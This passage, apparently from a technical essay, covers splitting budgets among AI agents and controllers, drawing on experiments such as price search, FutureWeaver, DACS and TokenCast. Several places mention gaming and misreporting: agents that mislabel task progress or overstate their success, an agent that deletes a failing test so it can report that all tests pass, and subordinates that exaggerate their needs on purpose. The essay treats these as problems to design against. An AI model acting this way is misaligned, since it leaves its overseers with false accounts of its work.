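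The split that maximises a product also maximises the sum of the logarithms, so the same search works with a slightly different formula:

*x* = max(0, (1/*b*) ln(*a*(*b* + λ)/λ))

Suppose the three curves above described stages of a single job. With 15 dollars, A would get about 10.4 dollars, B 4.6 and C nothing, nearly the reverse of the earlier split. Because A's *a* is 1.0, the job produces nothing if A gets no money. With 100 dollars, the split would be about 56, 32 and 12, close to the 51, 34 and 14 under the sum. In this example, the choice between a sum and a product matters mostly when money is short.

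### A test on coding problems

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both versions on 150 interview-level programming problems from the APPS collection. The problems were split evenly into easy, medium and hard, based on how well the same system did on them without a spending cap. The system had four stages: plan the solution, break the plan into subtasks, write the code, and review and revise it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did the first three. The larger GPT-4o, at about 17 times the price, did the last and acted as controller. In the main test, the budget for each problem was half of what the system spent on it without a cap, or about 1.2 cents on average.

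In their method, the controller estimates *a* for each stage, along with the number of tokens needed to reach about 50 per cent and about 90 per cent of the achievable quality. An ordinary program turns these estimates into curves, converts tokens into dollars and runs the price search to find the split. In the comparison method, the same model reads the same description of the stages and the budget, but chooses the split itself. Each method ran 15 times on every problem.

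| How the budget was split | Average score | Share of the uncapped score |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.572 | 100% |
| Price search, product | 0.540 | 94.4% |
| In proportion to past cost | 0.529 | 92.6% |
| Price search, sum | 0.526 | 92.0% |
| Model names the split | 0.504 | 88.1% |
| Model names the split after seeing the curves | 0.498 | 87.1% |
| Equal split | 0.488 | 85.4% |

With 80 per cent of the uncapped spending, the price search kept 98.1 per cent of the uncapped score using the sum and 97.5 per cent using the product, while the model's own split kept 94.3 per cent. The differences came from the medium and hard problems. No method was clearly ahead on easy problems at either of these budgets, presumably because even a poor split gave them enough computing.

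These scores are for the best version each run produced, chosen afterwards with tests the system never saw. Real users often have no such tests. Scoring the last valid version instead lowered all the scores, but the price search still scored 0.025 to 0.030 higher than the model's own split at half the budget.

#### Why the model's own split did worse

The model put about a quarter of the money into writing code and about half into revising, whether the problem was easy or hard and whether the budget was tight or loose. The price search gave revising 30 to 45 per cent on easy problems and 61 to 66 per cent on the others. When the budget for easy problems fell to 30 per cent of uncapped spending, the search cut the share for revising to between 11 and 19 per cent, while the model kept it at 47 per cent.

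Asking the model to reason step by step before naming a split slightly lowered its score, as did showing it the fitted curves. With the curves, the model had the same information as the search program but scored more than four points lower when it chose the split itself. A controller should therefore probably estimate the curves and let ordinary software calculate the split.

The model's split also left 30 per cent of the budget unspent, compared with about 20 per cent for the price search, because it gave some stages more money than they could use. The stage that breaks the plan into subtasks spent only 40 per cent of its share, while the revising stage could have used more. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen regard the leftover money as waste because the user had already committed it, but some of it is a saving if unspent money goes back to the user. The price search spent about 14 per cent more on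 the four stages than the model's split did, so part of its better score comes from buying more computation with the same budget.

#### Spending that comes in steps

One problem shows a weakness in the theory as well as in the model's split. The researchers chose it because the gap was wide, with nine of 15 runs succeeding under the product version and three of 15 under the model's own split. The revising stage could finish rewriting the program with about 1.3 cents. The model's split gave it 0.9 cents on average, and at that amount the rewrite tended to break off in the middle of a function, leaving a fragment that scored worse than the original draft.

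Here the first 0.9 cents bought nothing and the next 0.4 cents bought almost all of the gain, so returns did not diminish. When returns come in steps like this, equalising marginal returns can produce a bad split. For example, if two jobs each need 50 dollars before they yield anything usable and the budget is 60 dollars, giving each job 30 dollars wastes the whole budget.

The controller can fix this by setting a minimum useful amount for each job and comparing whole plans. Three jobs give only eight combinations of jobs to run or drop. For each combination, the controller sets aside the minimums and divides the rest by the marginal rule. It then keeps the plan with the highest total. Job A probably has such a minimum, because half a rewritten module is usually worse than the old one.

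### Simpler ways to split

The split by past cost needs no controller. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen measured how the system spent its money without a cap (9 per cent on planning, 5 on subtasks, 15 on code and 71 on revising) and applied those shares to every problem. This split clearly beat the model's own and tied with the sum version of the price search. The product version of the search beat it by 0.01, a difference that barely reached statistical significance.

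They object that someone has to measure past costs for every new system. That matters for a new system, but a company that runs the same kind of job every week already has the figures on its bills. A better reason for caution is that past cost does not measure usefulness. A stage that spends a lot of money without improving the result still gets a large share the next time. Here, the most expensive stage happened to be one where extra money helped.

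A second test used 114 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require linking several facts. The system worked in three stages: it answered the question directly, researched its parts, and combined the two results. When spending was capped at half the uncapped level, the sum version of the price search kept 92.4 per cent of the uncapped score, an equal split kept 92.3 per cent, and the model's own split kept 82.9 per cent.

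So the price search did no better than an equal split. Its own split was nearly equal, with 31, 39 and 30 per cent for the three stages, whereas the model put 67 per cent into the first stage and 11 into the last. The researchers count this in the method's favour, since it had no prior information that an even split would work. That is fair, but runs with the price search cost about 46 per cent more, largely because of the call to the controller. Someone who already knew that the three stages mattered about equally could have saved that money by dividing the budget evenly.

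### What it costs to decide

In the coding test, the controller's estimates cost about a third of a cent per problem. At the tight setting, this equaled roughly a third of the budget, and in the main results it comes on top of the budget. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen checked in two ways whether the better split was worth this cost.

The price search at 50 per cent of uncapped spending still beat an equal split at 80 per cent, by 0.027 with the sum and 0.041 with the product. Adding the cost of the controller brings the search to about 67 per cent, which is still less than the equal split spent.

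They also subtracted the controller's cost from the budget, both for the price search and for the model's own split. With a budget of 80 per cent of uncapped spending, the search kept a small lead on the coding problems (0.014) and a larger one on the questions (about 0.05). At 50 per cent, its lead on the questions was no longer distinguishable from chance. They did not test the split by past cost this way, but that split uses none of the budget to decide, so the product version's lead of 0.01 over it would probably disappear.

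The controller's call costs about the same whatever the size of the budget, so the problem is much smaller in the running example, where the budget is more than 8,000 times as large as in the coding test. Even if the estimates cost 10 cents, they would use a thousandth of that budget.

### Old models and guessed curves

The models that ran the stages in these tests date from 2024. Tests on 60 of the coding problems also used two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as controllers. The price search still did better, and neither newer model proposed better splits than GPT-4o had. But the stages still ran on the old models, and each problem cost about a cent. Agents that work for hours may have curves of a different shape, and they do not always work in fixed stages, which the method requires.

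The curves are also guesses. Nobody can check them for most stages, because only the finished program gets a score. Revision is the exception, because the researchers could compare the program before and after it. The controller had predicted quite well how quickly the gains from revision would level off. But the researchers scaled the height of its curve to fit the data, so the comparison tests only the predicted speed of leveling off.

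Further tests on the same 60 problems measured how much the guesses matter:

- Using the curves from a different problem lowered the score by 0.016.
- Assigning a problem's curves to the wrong stages lowered it by 0.026.
- Random errors of about 10 per cent, mostly shared by all the curves, made no clear difference.
- Errors of about 50 per cent, also mostly shared, lowered the score by 0.050 and wiped out the advantage over the model's own split.

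The guesses are therefore informative, and small errors in them are harmless, as one would expect from the three-job example, where small mistakes made little difference. A controller that has records of similar jobs should fit its curves to them. Without records, a guess is good enough to show that documentation needs less money than a rewrite, but not to justify choosing 51 dollars over 46.

### Controllers trained to spend well

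A controller can also learn from experience how to spend. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that creates a subordinate agent for each subtask and chooses its instructions, tools and model. The controller aims to maximise success minus λ times cost. This λ is closely related to the shadow price, but someone sets it in advance and spending depends on it, whereas the price search finds λ from a fixed budget. Setting λ requires knowing what a solved task is worth, and does not cap total spending.

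They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 recorded examples of a stronger model acting as controller. On GAIA, a set of 165 practical questions that require searching and tools, this raised accuracy from 57.0 to 68.5 per cent. It also raised the cost per question from 36 to 68 cents, because the trained controller made 56 per cent more attempts. A correct answer cost 63 cents on average before the training, and each additional correct answer gained by the training cost about 2.80 dollars. Whether that is worth paying depends on λ, which this training did not use.

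In a second experiment, a model read the records, scores and costs of past runs and rewrote the controller's instructions over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.2 per cent, while the cost fell from 70 to 57 cents. The accuracy gain is five questions and could be luck. The saving of nearly a fifth is more interesting, because it required no training of the controller and did not reduce accuracy.

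Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, trained a controller with 7 billion parameters to take cost into account. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. During training, they tried several next steps from the same point in a task and followed each one to the end. A step earned one reward for leading to correct answers and another for costing less than the alternatives. A third reward went to plans that were complete enough to run.

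On seven sets of tasks, the trained controller scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the best competing method and achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token. The token count includes only the subordinate agents' output, weighted by price, and excludes the controller's own tokens and the computing used to train it. During training, the controller raised the share of work it gave to the cheaper of two agents from 59 to 75 per cent on mathematics problems and lowered it from 55 to 32 per cent on simulated household tasks. This resembles the marginal rule, with the extra money going where a stronger agent makes more difference.

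When Liu and colleagues removed the reward for low cost, token use rose by 24 to 82 per cent and performance fell slightly. The reward favours cheaper steps but does not cap total spending, so a user with exactly 100 dollars would still have to enforce that limit separately.

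## Revising the division while the work is under way

The split of 51, 34 and 14 dollars in the three-job example depends on curves that the controller guessed before any agent had started. After the agents have spent 20 dollars, the controller has better evidence: how many bugs they have fixed, which tests the rewrite passes, and how fast each job is using up its share. Revising the split is worthwhile when this evidence could shift a substantial sum between jobs, since small errors in a split do little harm. On small jobs it may never be worthwhile, and Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that re-splitting the budget mid-run did not help.

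The division needs more correction when jobs are longer. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Human judgments of difficulty were a weak guide to token use. Of the problems that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

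### When more work is worth its cost

Russell and Wefald's *value of computation* gives a rule for when to stop:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after computing − value of the best choice now − cost of the time

An agent should continue while the expected gain from further spending exceeds what the same money would gain elsewhere. Suppose the rewrite has produced a draft worth 0.50, and another 10 dollars would give a 30 per cent chance of a draft worth 0.80. The controller can keep whichever draft is better, so the expected gain is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.09. Because the budget is fixed, spending the 10 dollars here means giving up about 0.072 elsewhere, at the earlier shadow price of 0.0072 per dollar, so the agent should continue. If the chance were only 20 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.06 and the agent should stop. Money already spent on the draft does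 not affect the decision.

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, notes that computing is also pointless when the result cannot change the decision. This applies to monitoring too, so if the controller will accept the current draft whatever a reviewer finds, it should skip the review.

When returns come in jumps, a controller that considers only the next stage of work can stop too early, because that stage may yield nothing by itself. The controller has to evaluate such a stage together with the stages that follow.

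### Work that can stop at any time

An *anytime algorithm* can stop at any moment and return an answer, which tends to be better the longer the algorithm has run. Its *performance profile* shows the expected quality for each amount of running time. In the 1990s, Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell worked out how to divide time among several such algorithms when one uses the output of another. They also studied *contract algorithms*, whose running time must be set in advance and which may return nothing useful if stopped early. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with twice as much time on each run, makes it interruptible, but reaching a given quality can take up to four times as long as a single run with the right amount of time.

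The quality curves for Jobs A, B and C are performance profiles. Job B, the list of bugs, is close to an anytime algorithm, because every fixed bug stays fixed if the budget runs out. Job A is closer to a contract algorithm, because it has a minimum useful amount. The controller can make Job A more interruptible by telling the agent to save a working version after each stage.

Performance profiles are less reliable for agents than for ordinary algorithms, because two runs on the same task can go very differently. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The most expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The extra spending did not necessarily cause failures, since an agent that gets stuck both spends more and fails more often. Repeated edits appear in the log,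 so a controller can detect them without asking the agent about its progress.

### Successive halving

When several agents try rival approaches to one job, the controller can start them all and shift computing budget to those that do best. *Successive halving*, which machine-learning researchers use to choose among training settings, does this in rounds. Suppose eight approaches share a budget of 96 units, split into three rounds of 32. After each round, the controller scores the approaches and drops the worse half.

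| Round | Approaches | Units each this round | Units each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

Each of the two finalists has received 28 units, compared with the 12 it would have received under an equal split. The four approaches that the controller dropped first used only 16 units in total.

The method fails when the best approach starts slowly. Suppose seven approaches improve quickly but can never exceed a quality of 0.6, while the eighth improves slowly towards 1.0. (The table uses the same kind of curve as the three jobs, with speeds of 0.3 and 0.05.)

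| Units spent | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 28 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The slow starter would overtake the others at about 18 units, but the controller drops it after 4. An equal split among eight approaches would also miss it, because each would get only 12 units. Trying four approaches with 24 units each would reveal it, with a quality of 0.70, if it was one of the four. So if slow starters are likely, the controller should try fewer approaches for longer, at the risk of leaving out the best one.

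In the running example, successive halving suits rival rewrites of the module in Job A, but not the split between Jobs A, B and C, because the product needs all three. Successive halving also requires a quick way to score unfinished work. The three rounds above involve 14 assessments, which would take the engineer 84 minutes at 6 minutes each, so automatic tests would have to do most of the scoring.

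### Deciding one step at a time

A controller can also leave the budget undivided and decide on each expense as it arises. In *FutureWeaver*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a controller for tasks with a fixed dollar limit. It first runs on 30 practice questions to measure each agent's average cost. A model also reads the successful practice runs and turns recurring patterns into reusable workflows, such as searching the web and then reading the pages found.

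During a task, the controller proposes several possible next steps, each with a rough plan for the rest of the work. It then scores every proposal:

score = √(agreement × past success) + affordability

Agreement is the share of proposals that chose the same agent or workflow. Past success is how often practice runs with similar subtasks ended in a right answer. Affordability is the proposal's share of the rough plans that fit within the remaining budget. The controller carries out the step with the highest score, subtracts what the step actually used from the budget, and plans again.

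These are the percentages of correct answers with Claude models on GAIA, the set of practical questions that Ruan and colleagues also used.

| Method | Limit of 20 cents | Limit of 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| With workflows, budget not stated | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| With workflows, budget stated | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| FutureWeaver | 38.9 | 48.2 |

The ordinary controller gained nothing from the larger budget. At 50 cents, FutureWeaver scored 12.4 points higher than the ordinary controller. The workflows and a stated budget account for 7.4 of those points, and the planning accounts for the other 5. On a web-research test and a coding test, the planning added between 0.2 and 1.5 points. A controller that knows its remaining budget and has good workflows therefore gets much of the benefit without the planning.

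Planning took 15 to 20 per cent of the total cost in the runs with Claude. The limits include planning but not the practice runs. Costs in the practice runs differed from the later averages by 7 to 24 per cent and were usually lower, but the controller corrected for this by checking the remaining money after each step. One weakness of the score is that affordability rewards plans that fit the budget whether or not they are likely to work. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old, and newer ones may manage a budget better without this help.

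### Letting subordinates ask for changes

FutureWeaver's controller can change course only when an agent or workflow returns a result. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be too late. Suppose an agent works for 20 steps, a tool fails at a random point, and the controller has to respond within 4 steps to save the work. If the controller can respond only when the agent finishes, it will be in time only if the tool fails in the last 4 steps, a 20 per cent chance. That chance shrinks as the agent works for more steps before returning a result.

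In their system, a subordinate can pause at any step and hand control back to the controller. It sends a summary of its progress, a request, and tool output that supports the request. It may ask for a different task, more background information, other tools or a larger step budget. The controller then changes the assignment or stops the agent. An agent that continues keeps its whole history. Ruan and colleagues' controller instead waits for an agent to finish and then creates a new one.

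Feng and colleagues tested this system with three models as subordinates. On GAIA2, where circumstances change during a task (for instance, someone replies to an email), it solved 47.7, 53.9 and 55.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 39.8, 46.9 and 44.5 per cent for the best competing system with each model. On software problems, it led by one point with every model. Pausing to revise thus helped most where the original instructions went out of date.

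Asking to change the task helped agents more than asking for a larger step budget. Success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 points when the researchers blocked changes to the task, and by 6.3 points when they blocked changes to the step budget. Removing the supporting evidence from the messages also did more harm than removing the summary or the request. A controller should therefore ask an agent that requests a larger budget to show why it needs one.

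The messages saved more than they cost. In one comparison on GAIA2, they made up 9 per cent of the total cost, which was 40 per cent lower than with Ruan and colleagues' system. On the original GAIA, they made up an estimated 35 per cent, and the saving was 11 per cent. Feng and colleagues also tried having the controller check in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Frequent checks helped agents recover from lost tools but interrupted useful work and could lower overall success. When agents asked for help themselves, they recovered from 92 per cent of tool losses, with an average delay of 1.67 steps.

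Agents do not always ask so promptly. In one of the published examples, an agent had to find the 2020 population of Greenland that Wikipedia listed on 1 January 2021. It took 26 actions, nearly all of them searches, before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The controller gave it a tool for running code, an example of how to query Wikipedia's history, and 15 more steps. The agent found the number with its next action. A controller that watched the log for repeated searches could have stepped in much sooner.

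### Budgets passed down a tree

Subordinates may have subordinates of their own, so a budget passes down a tree. The research organisation Ought explored such trees with human participants in its work on *factored cognition*. Each participant worked briefly on one part of a question and could pass smaller questions to others, who saw only their own part.

Suppose the person or agent at the top of a tree has 1,000 minutes. Everyone in the tree spends 15 minutes on their own part and divides the rest equally among three others.

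| Level | Workers | Minutes each receives | Minutes each passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 985 |
| 2 | 3 | 328 | 313 |
| 3 | 9 | 104 | 89 |
| 4 | 27 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 81 | 4.9 | none |

The budget is enough to staff four levels, whose 40 workers use 600 minutes. Splitting the remaining 400 minutes among the 81 workers on the fifth level would give each less than 5 minutes, which is too little to use because each needs 15.

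With *k* subordinates per worker and *c* minutes of work each, a tree of *d* levels needs

*c*(*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

minutes. A fifth level would bring the total to 1,815 minutes, about three times the 600 that four levels use. Deep trees are therefore expensive even when each worker does little.

Workers can avoid the waste by checking, before they delegate, whether each share would be large enough to use. In this tree, workers on the fourth level should keep all 30 minutes for their own part. It also helps if subordinates return unspent time to their parent, since some questions turn out to be easy and the parent can give the time to a harder one. An equal division ignores these differences, but the parent has to know which question is harder to divide the time unequally.

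### What agents know about their own needs

Subordinates estimate poorly how much more they need, even though they have seen their own tasks up close. In Bai and colleagues' study, agents could inspect the code before estimating how many tokens a fix would take, but the correlation between estimate and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. For two older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task, although for GPT-5.2 it cost under 6 per cent as much. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that estimates of time were also poor, wrong by a factor of 5 to 10 on six agent tasks.

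Estimates made during the work have similar faults. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own run up to some point and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that later failed, after using 60 per cent of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70 per cent of the time that success was possible.

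Even these late warnings are useful. Stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on what agents could do with the saved tokens elsewhere.

Agents' reports of their own progress are unreliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents label each message with the stage of the task, and checked the labels against the actual state of the system. Labels from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct at least 87 per cent of the time before the agents acted and after they finished, but at most 11.5 per cent of the time in between, when the agents mostly named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra's labels were always correct in the middle of a task, once the researchers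 allowed for its formatting, but it labelled only 48 per cent of finished tasks as finished. A controller that relied on its labels would often keep reserving budget for finished tasks.

Agents also overrate the work they have completed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini put its success rate at 77 per cent after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work tended to make its estimates more realistic. Training may also help. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), small models scored the progress of runs. Before training, their scores averaged less than 2 points higher for runs that would succeed than for runs that would fail. Training widened the gap to between 6 and 32 points.

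#### Forecasts from outside the agent

A separate program can forecast an agent's token use from its log. This is difficult mainly because the agent rereads its accumulated context with every call to the model. If it opens a 10,000-token file with 30 calls left, that file adds about 300,000 tokens of reading. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a program on past runs to predict the number of remaining calls and the growth of the context. The program updates its forecast after each call.

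Before work began on software problems with GPT-5.4, the program's forecast of total tokens was off by 144,000 on average, only slightly better than the agent's own estimate, which was off by 152,000. Once the work was under way, the program's average error fell to 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the agent. Anyone budgeting with such forecasts should therefore start with a rough split and rely on them only after some calls.

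When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, stopping rules based on the forecasts used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed cap, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. They did not check whether those runs had solved the problem. The program needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its mid-run forecasts had 47 per cent more error than the agents' own estimates, but after training on 20 examples they had 15 per cent less.

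### What prices and auctions can fix

Subordinates might also misstate their needs on purpose. An agent trained only to finish its own subtask has a reason to ask for more than its fair share. The studies above measure mistakes, mostly asking for too little, and do not test for deliberate exaggeration.

Prices can discourage exaggeration. The controller can announce a shadow price and let each agent buy budget as long as it expects the next dollar to add more value than that price. Alternatively, it can run a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that knows what the budget is worth to it cannot do better than bid that amount, because bidding higher could only win it extra auctions in which it overpays.

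This works only if the payment matters to the bidder. A language-model agent has no use for leftover money unless its instructions or training give it one. The jobs' values also depend on each other. Documentation for the new module is worth little if the rewrite fails, so separate auctions for Jobs A and C can result in a combination nobody wants.

An auction also can't correct the agents' mistaken estimates. Suppose another 10 dollars would add 0.05 to the quality of each of three tasks, but the agents estimate 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. The agent that estimated 0.09 gets the money, even though all three bid honestly. Poor forecasts also make it harder for companies to set prices for their customers. A fixed price per job would move the risk of an overrun to the provider, but Bai and colleagues expect charging by use to remain the most practical option until forecasts improve.

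Records of earlier jobs help more. If an agent's estimates are usually half of what it spends, the controller can double them. This corrects the average error but not the scatter in individual estimates, and even with a correlation of 0.39, estimates account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in actual use. The controller should therefore release money in instalments. For example, it could release Job A's 51 dollars about 10 at a time, each after the rewrite passes a further set of tests, and move the rest to Job B if progress stops.

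## Deciding what the agents report to the controller

Releasing Job A's budget in instalments works only if the controller can tell whether the rewrite is progressing. It has to learn this from what the agents send, but they produce far more text than it can read.

Suppose each of the twelve agents produces a log of 40,000 tokens an hour, including its reasoning, its commands and their results. If the controller can read only 60,000 of the 480,000 tokens they produce together, seven eighths of the material must be dropped or condensed. Each agent submits 5 changes an hour, so each change comes with an average of 8,000 tokens of log, of which the controller can read 1,000. A language model could read faster, but the budget usually limits how much it reads, since every token costs money, and so does the context window, since an hour of full logs would not fit into 200,000 tokens.

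A condensed log holds no more information than the original, by the data processing inequality, though a model may make better use of the shorter version. The important questions are which facts the report leaves out and who chooses them.

### Five reporting formats

| Format | Tokens the controller reads per hour | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 480,000 | Facts buried in the text |
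| Fixed status fields | 12,000 | Anything no field covers |
| Free summaries | 48,000 | Anything the agent leaves out |
| Reports only on exceptions | 6,000 | Problems the agent does not notice |
| Status fields for all, full detail for one agent at a time | 60,000 | Problems in logs it does not open |

(The table assumes a status entry of 200 tokens or a summary of 800 for each change, and a 1,000-token exception report on one change in ten. The last row adds the full logs of six changes to the status entries.)

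Fixed fields are easy to compare across agents, and ordinary software can sort and check them. But they miss events that nobody planned for. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test can truthfully report that all tests pass.

A free summary could mention the deleted test, if the agent thinks it matters. Summaries also deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, cites a system in which repeated rewriting shrank an 18,282-token context to 122 tokens. The system's accuracy then fell below its level with no accumulated notes.

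Reporting only exceptions takes the least attention, but the controller can't tell an agent that is doing well from one that is stuck and hasn't detected it, because neither sends a report. Since agents in failing runs usually go on predicting success, software should also check the log and report exceptions, for example when an agent edits the same file for the fifth time.

### Full detail for one agent at a time

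Patel's system, DACS for short, combines brief status entries with full detail on whichever agent needs a decision.

1. After every step, each agent updates its entry in a shared list. The entry holds the agent's name, its task (at most 50 tokens), its state (running, blocked, waiting or complete), a summary of its latest output (at most 100 tokens) and an urgency level. The whole entry should stay within 200 tokens.
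2. The controller normally sees only this list.
3. An agent that reaches a decision it cannot make alone sends a request. It contains the question, the relevant background and whether the agent has had to stop.
4. The controller opens a focus session. Software gives it that agent's task, their earlier exchanges and the agent's current output, along with the status entries of the other agents. If this is too long, the software shortens the entries of the less urgent agents and leaves the material on the agent in focus intact.
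5. The controller answers and returns to the list. Other requests wait, although a highly urgent one can interrupt the session.

Patel compared DACS with a controller that saw the full material of every agent in every call. In the first tests, scripted agents asked prepared questions about unrelated jobs, such as writing a search tree or cleaning a data file. An answer counted as correct if it contained an expected keyword.

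| Agents | Correct with DACS | Correct when seeing everything | Tokens per call with DACS | Tokens per call when seeing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 561 | 1,191 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 633 | 1,720 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 816 | 2,883 |

DACS also scored higher when the agents' jobs depended on one another, with 94.0 per cent against 56.7 per cent, although seeing everything should have helped in that case. With three agents that each needed 15 decisions instead of about three, it scored 98.4 per cent against 44.2 per cent.

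These gaps are suspiciously large. The model had a context window of more than 200,000 tokens, and 2,883 tokens is only a few pages. A capable model seldom misses information in a text that short, so the prompt's layout may have caused some of the failures, for instance by not making clear which agent was asking.

A later test with real agents is better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran both the agents and the controller, and the agents wrote their own questions. DACS answered 79.8 per cent correctly with three agents and 83.7 per cent with five, compared with 62.6 and 63.3 per cent for the controller that received everything. A second model acting as judge found similar gaps. DACS's lead was about three points larger with five agents than with three, but that difference could easily be chance with ten runs per condition, and the other controller's score did not fall. The larger lead is therefore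 weaker support than Patel suggests for the claim that isolation matters more as the number of agents grows.

The tests also gave the controller little to read. The full material on an agent came to around 500 tokens in the first tests, and each additional agent added only about 36 tokens to a focus session, well under the limit of 200. Coding agents with 8,000 tokens of log per change would make sessions much longer. With twelve agents and full-length entries, the controller would also reread 2,200 tokens of status entries in each session. In the running example, this rereading reduces the number of logs it can open from six an hour to four.

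#### The cost of waiting

The main drawback of focus sessions is that agents must queue for them, and Patel did not measure the waiting times. Suppose a session takes one minute and all twelve agents ask for one at once, perhaps because the controller has just changed a part of the program that they all use. The last agent waits 11 minutes, and the twelve wait a total of 66 minutes. With *N* agents, the total is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 minutes, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the total wait.

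In DACS, an agent with a request of medium urgency avoids standing idle by continuing on a default course until the answer arrives, though it may then have to redo the work. Several copies of the controller could also hold sessions in parallel to reduce waiting, but they might give two agents contradictory instructions.

### A different allowance for each reader

A 200-token entry may be too short for the rewrite and too long for the documentation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-Router*, tested a system that adjusts such limits. The system decides what agents read from a shared memory, not what they report to a controller, but both tasks require fitting the most useful text into a limited number of tokens.

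Before each call, a small trained network sets the agent's allowance at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, based on the agent's role, the stage of the task and recent figures such as token use and delay. Another network scores each record in the memory for its relevance to that role at that stage. Software then fills the allowance, starting with the records that have the most relevance per token. If a single record scores higher than the whole selection combined, the agent gets that record instead.

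The network that sets the allowance learns by reinforcement, with the reward

quality − λ₁ × tokens − λ₂ × time

where the two λs set the price of tokens and of delay. The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5 mini.

| Test | All agents read everything | 2,048 tokens each | Fixed allowance per role | Learned allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts (HotPotQA) | 74.6 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
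| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 59.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 56.5 | 62.9 | 65.6 | 65.3 |

The learned allowance used 29 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than reading everything. Most of the improvement in scores came from selecting records, since a uniform allowance of 2,048 tokens already achieved it. A fixed allowance for each role, which the researchers tuned on practice tasks, matched the learned one in quality but used 9 to 16 per cent more tokens. A company with records of past jobs could therefore set fixed allowances by trial and skip the training, unless it runs so many agents that saving about a tenth of the tokens matters.

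Reading less may explain only part of the higher scores, and the order of the records may matter as much as their number. On the linked-fact questions, the shared memory averaged about 3,200 tokens, so an agent allowed 4,096 could see nearly all of it. Agents with that allowance still scored 82.0, compared with 74.6 for the system that sent everything.

Selection can also discard a record needed for the answer. In a failure that Liu and colleagues describe, the scoring network gave a high rating to an outdated note about Cambridge. The note took up part of the searching agent's allowance and pushed out the necessary evidence about a river, and the agent had no sign that anything was missing.

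### The one exact threshold

These experiments measure how well a controller does with less text, but not how little it can read before it loses control. Control theory gives an exact minimum for one kind of system.

Suppose a machine's deviation from its target doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it, and the controller learns about the deviation only through a channel that carries a fixed number of bits per step. If the controller knows that the deviation lies in an interval of width 1, the interval will have width 2 after the next step. With one bit, the controller can learn which half contains the true value, which brings the width back to 1. One bit per step therefore keeps the uncertainty from growing, but the controller needs more than one to reduce it.

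If the deviation grows by a factor *a* and the channel carries *R* bits, each step changes the width of the interval from *w* to

|*a*|*w* / 2^*R*

which is smaller than *w* only if *R* is greater than log₂|*a*|. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the condition for a linear system with several growth factors *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

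*R* > the sum of log₂|*aᵢ*| over all factors of size 1 or more

Factors below 1 need no bits because those deviations die out on their own. This result is called the *data-rate theorem*. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter also derived this threshold. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) covers systems with random disturbances.

With a growth factor of 2, each system needs log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. The channel's rate must exceed the total that the systems need, so a channel of 8 bits per step can support at most seven such systems, however the messages are encoded.

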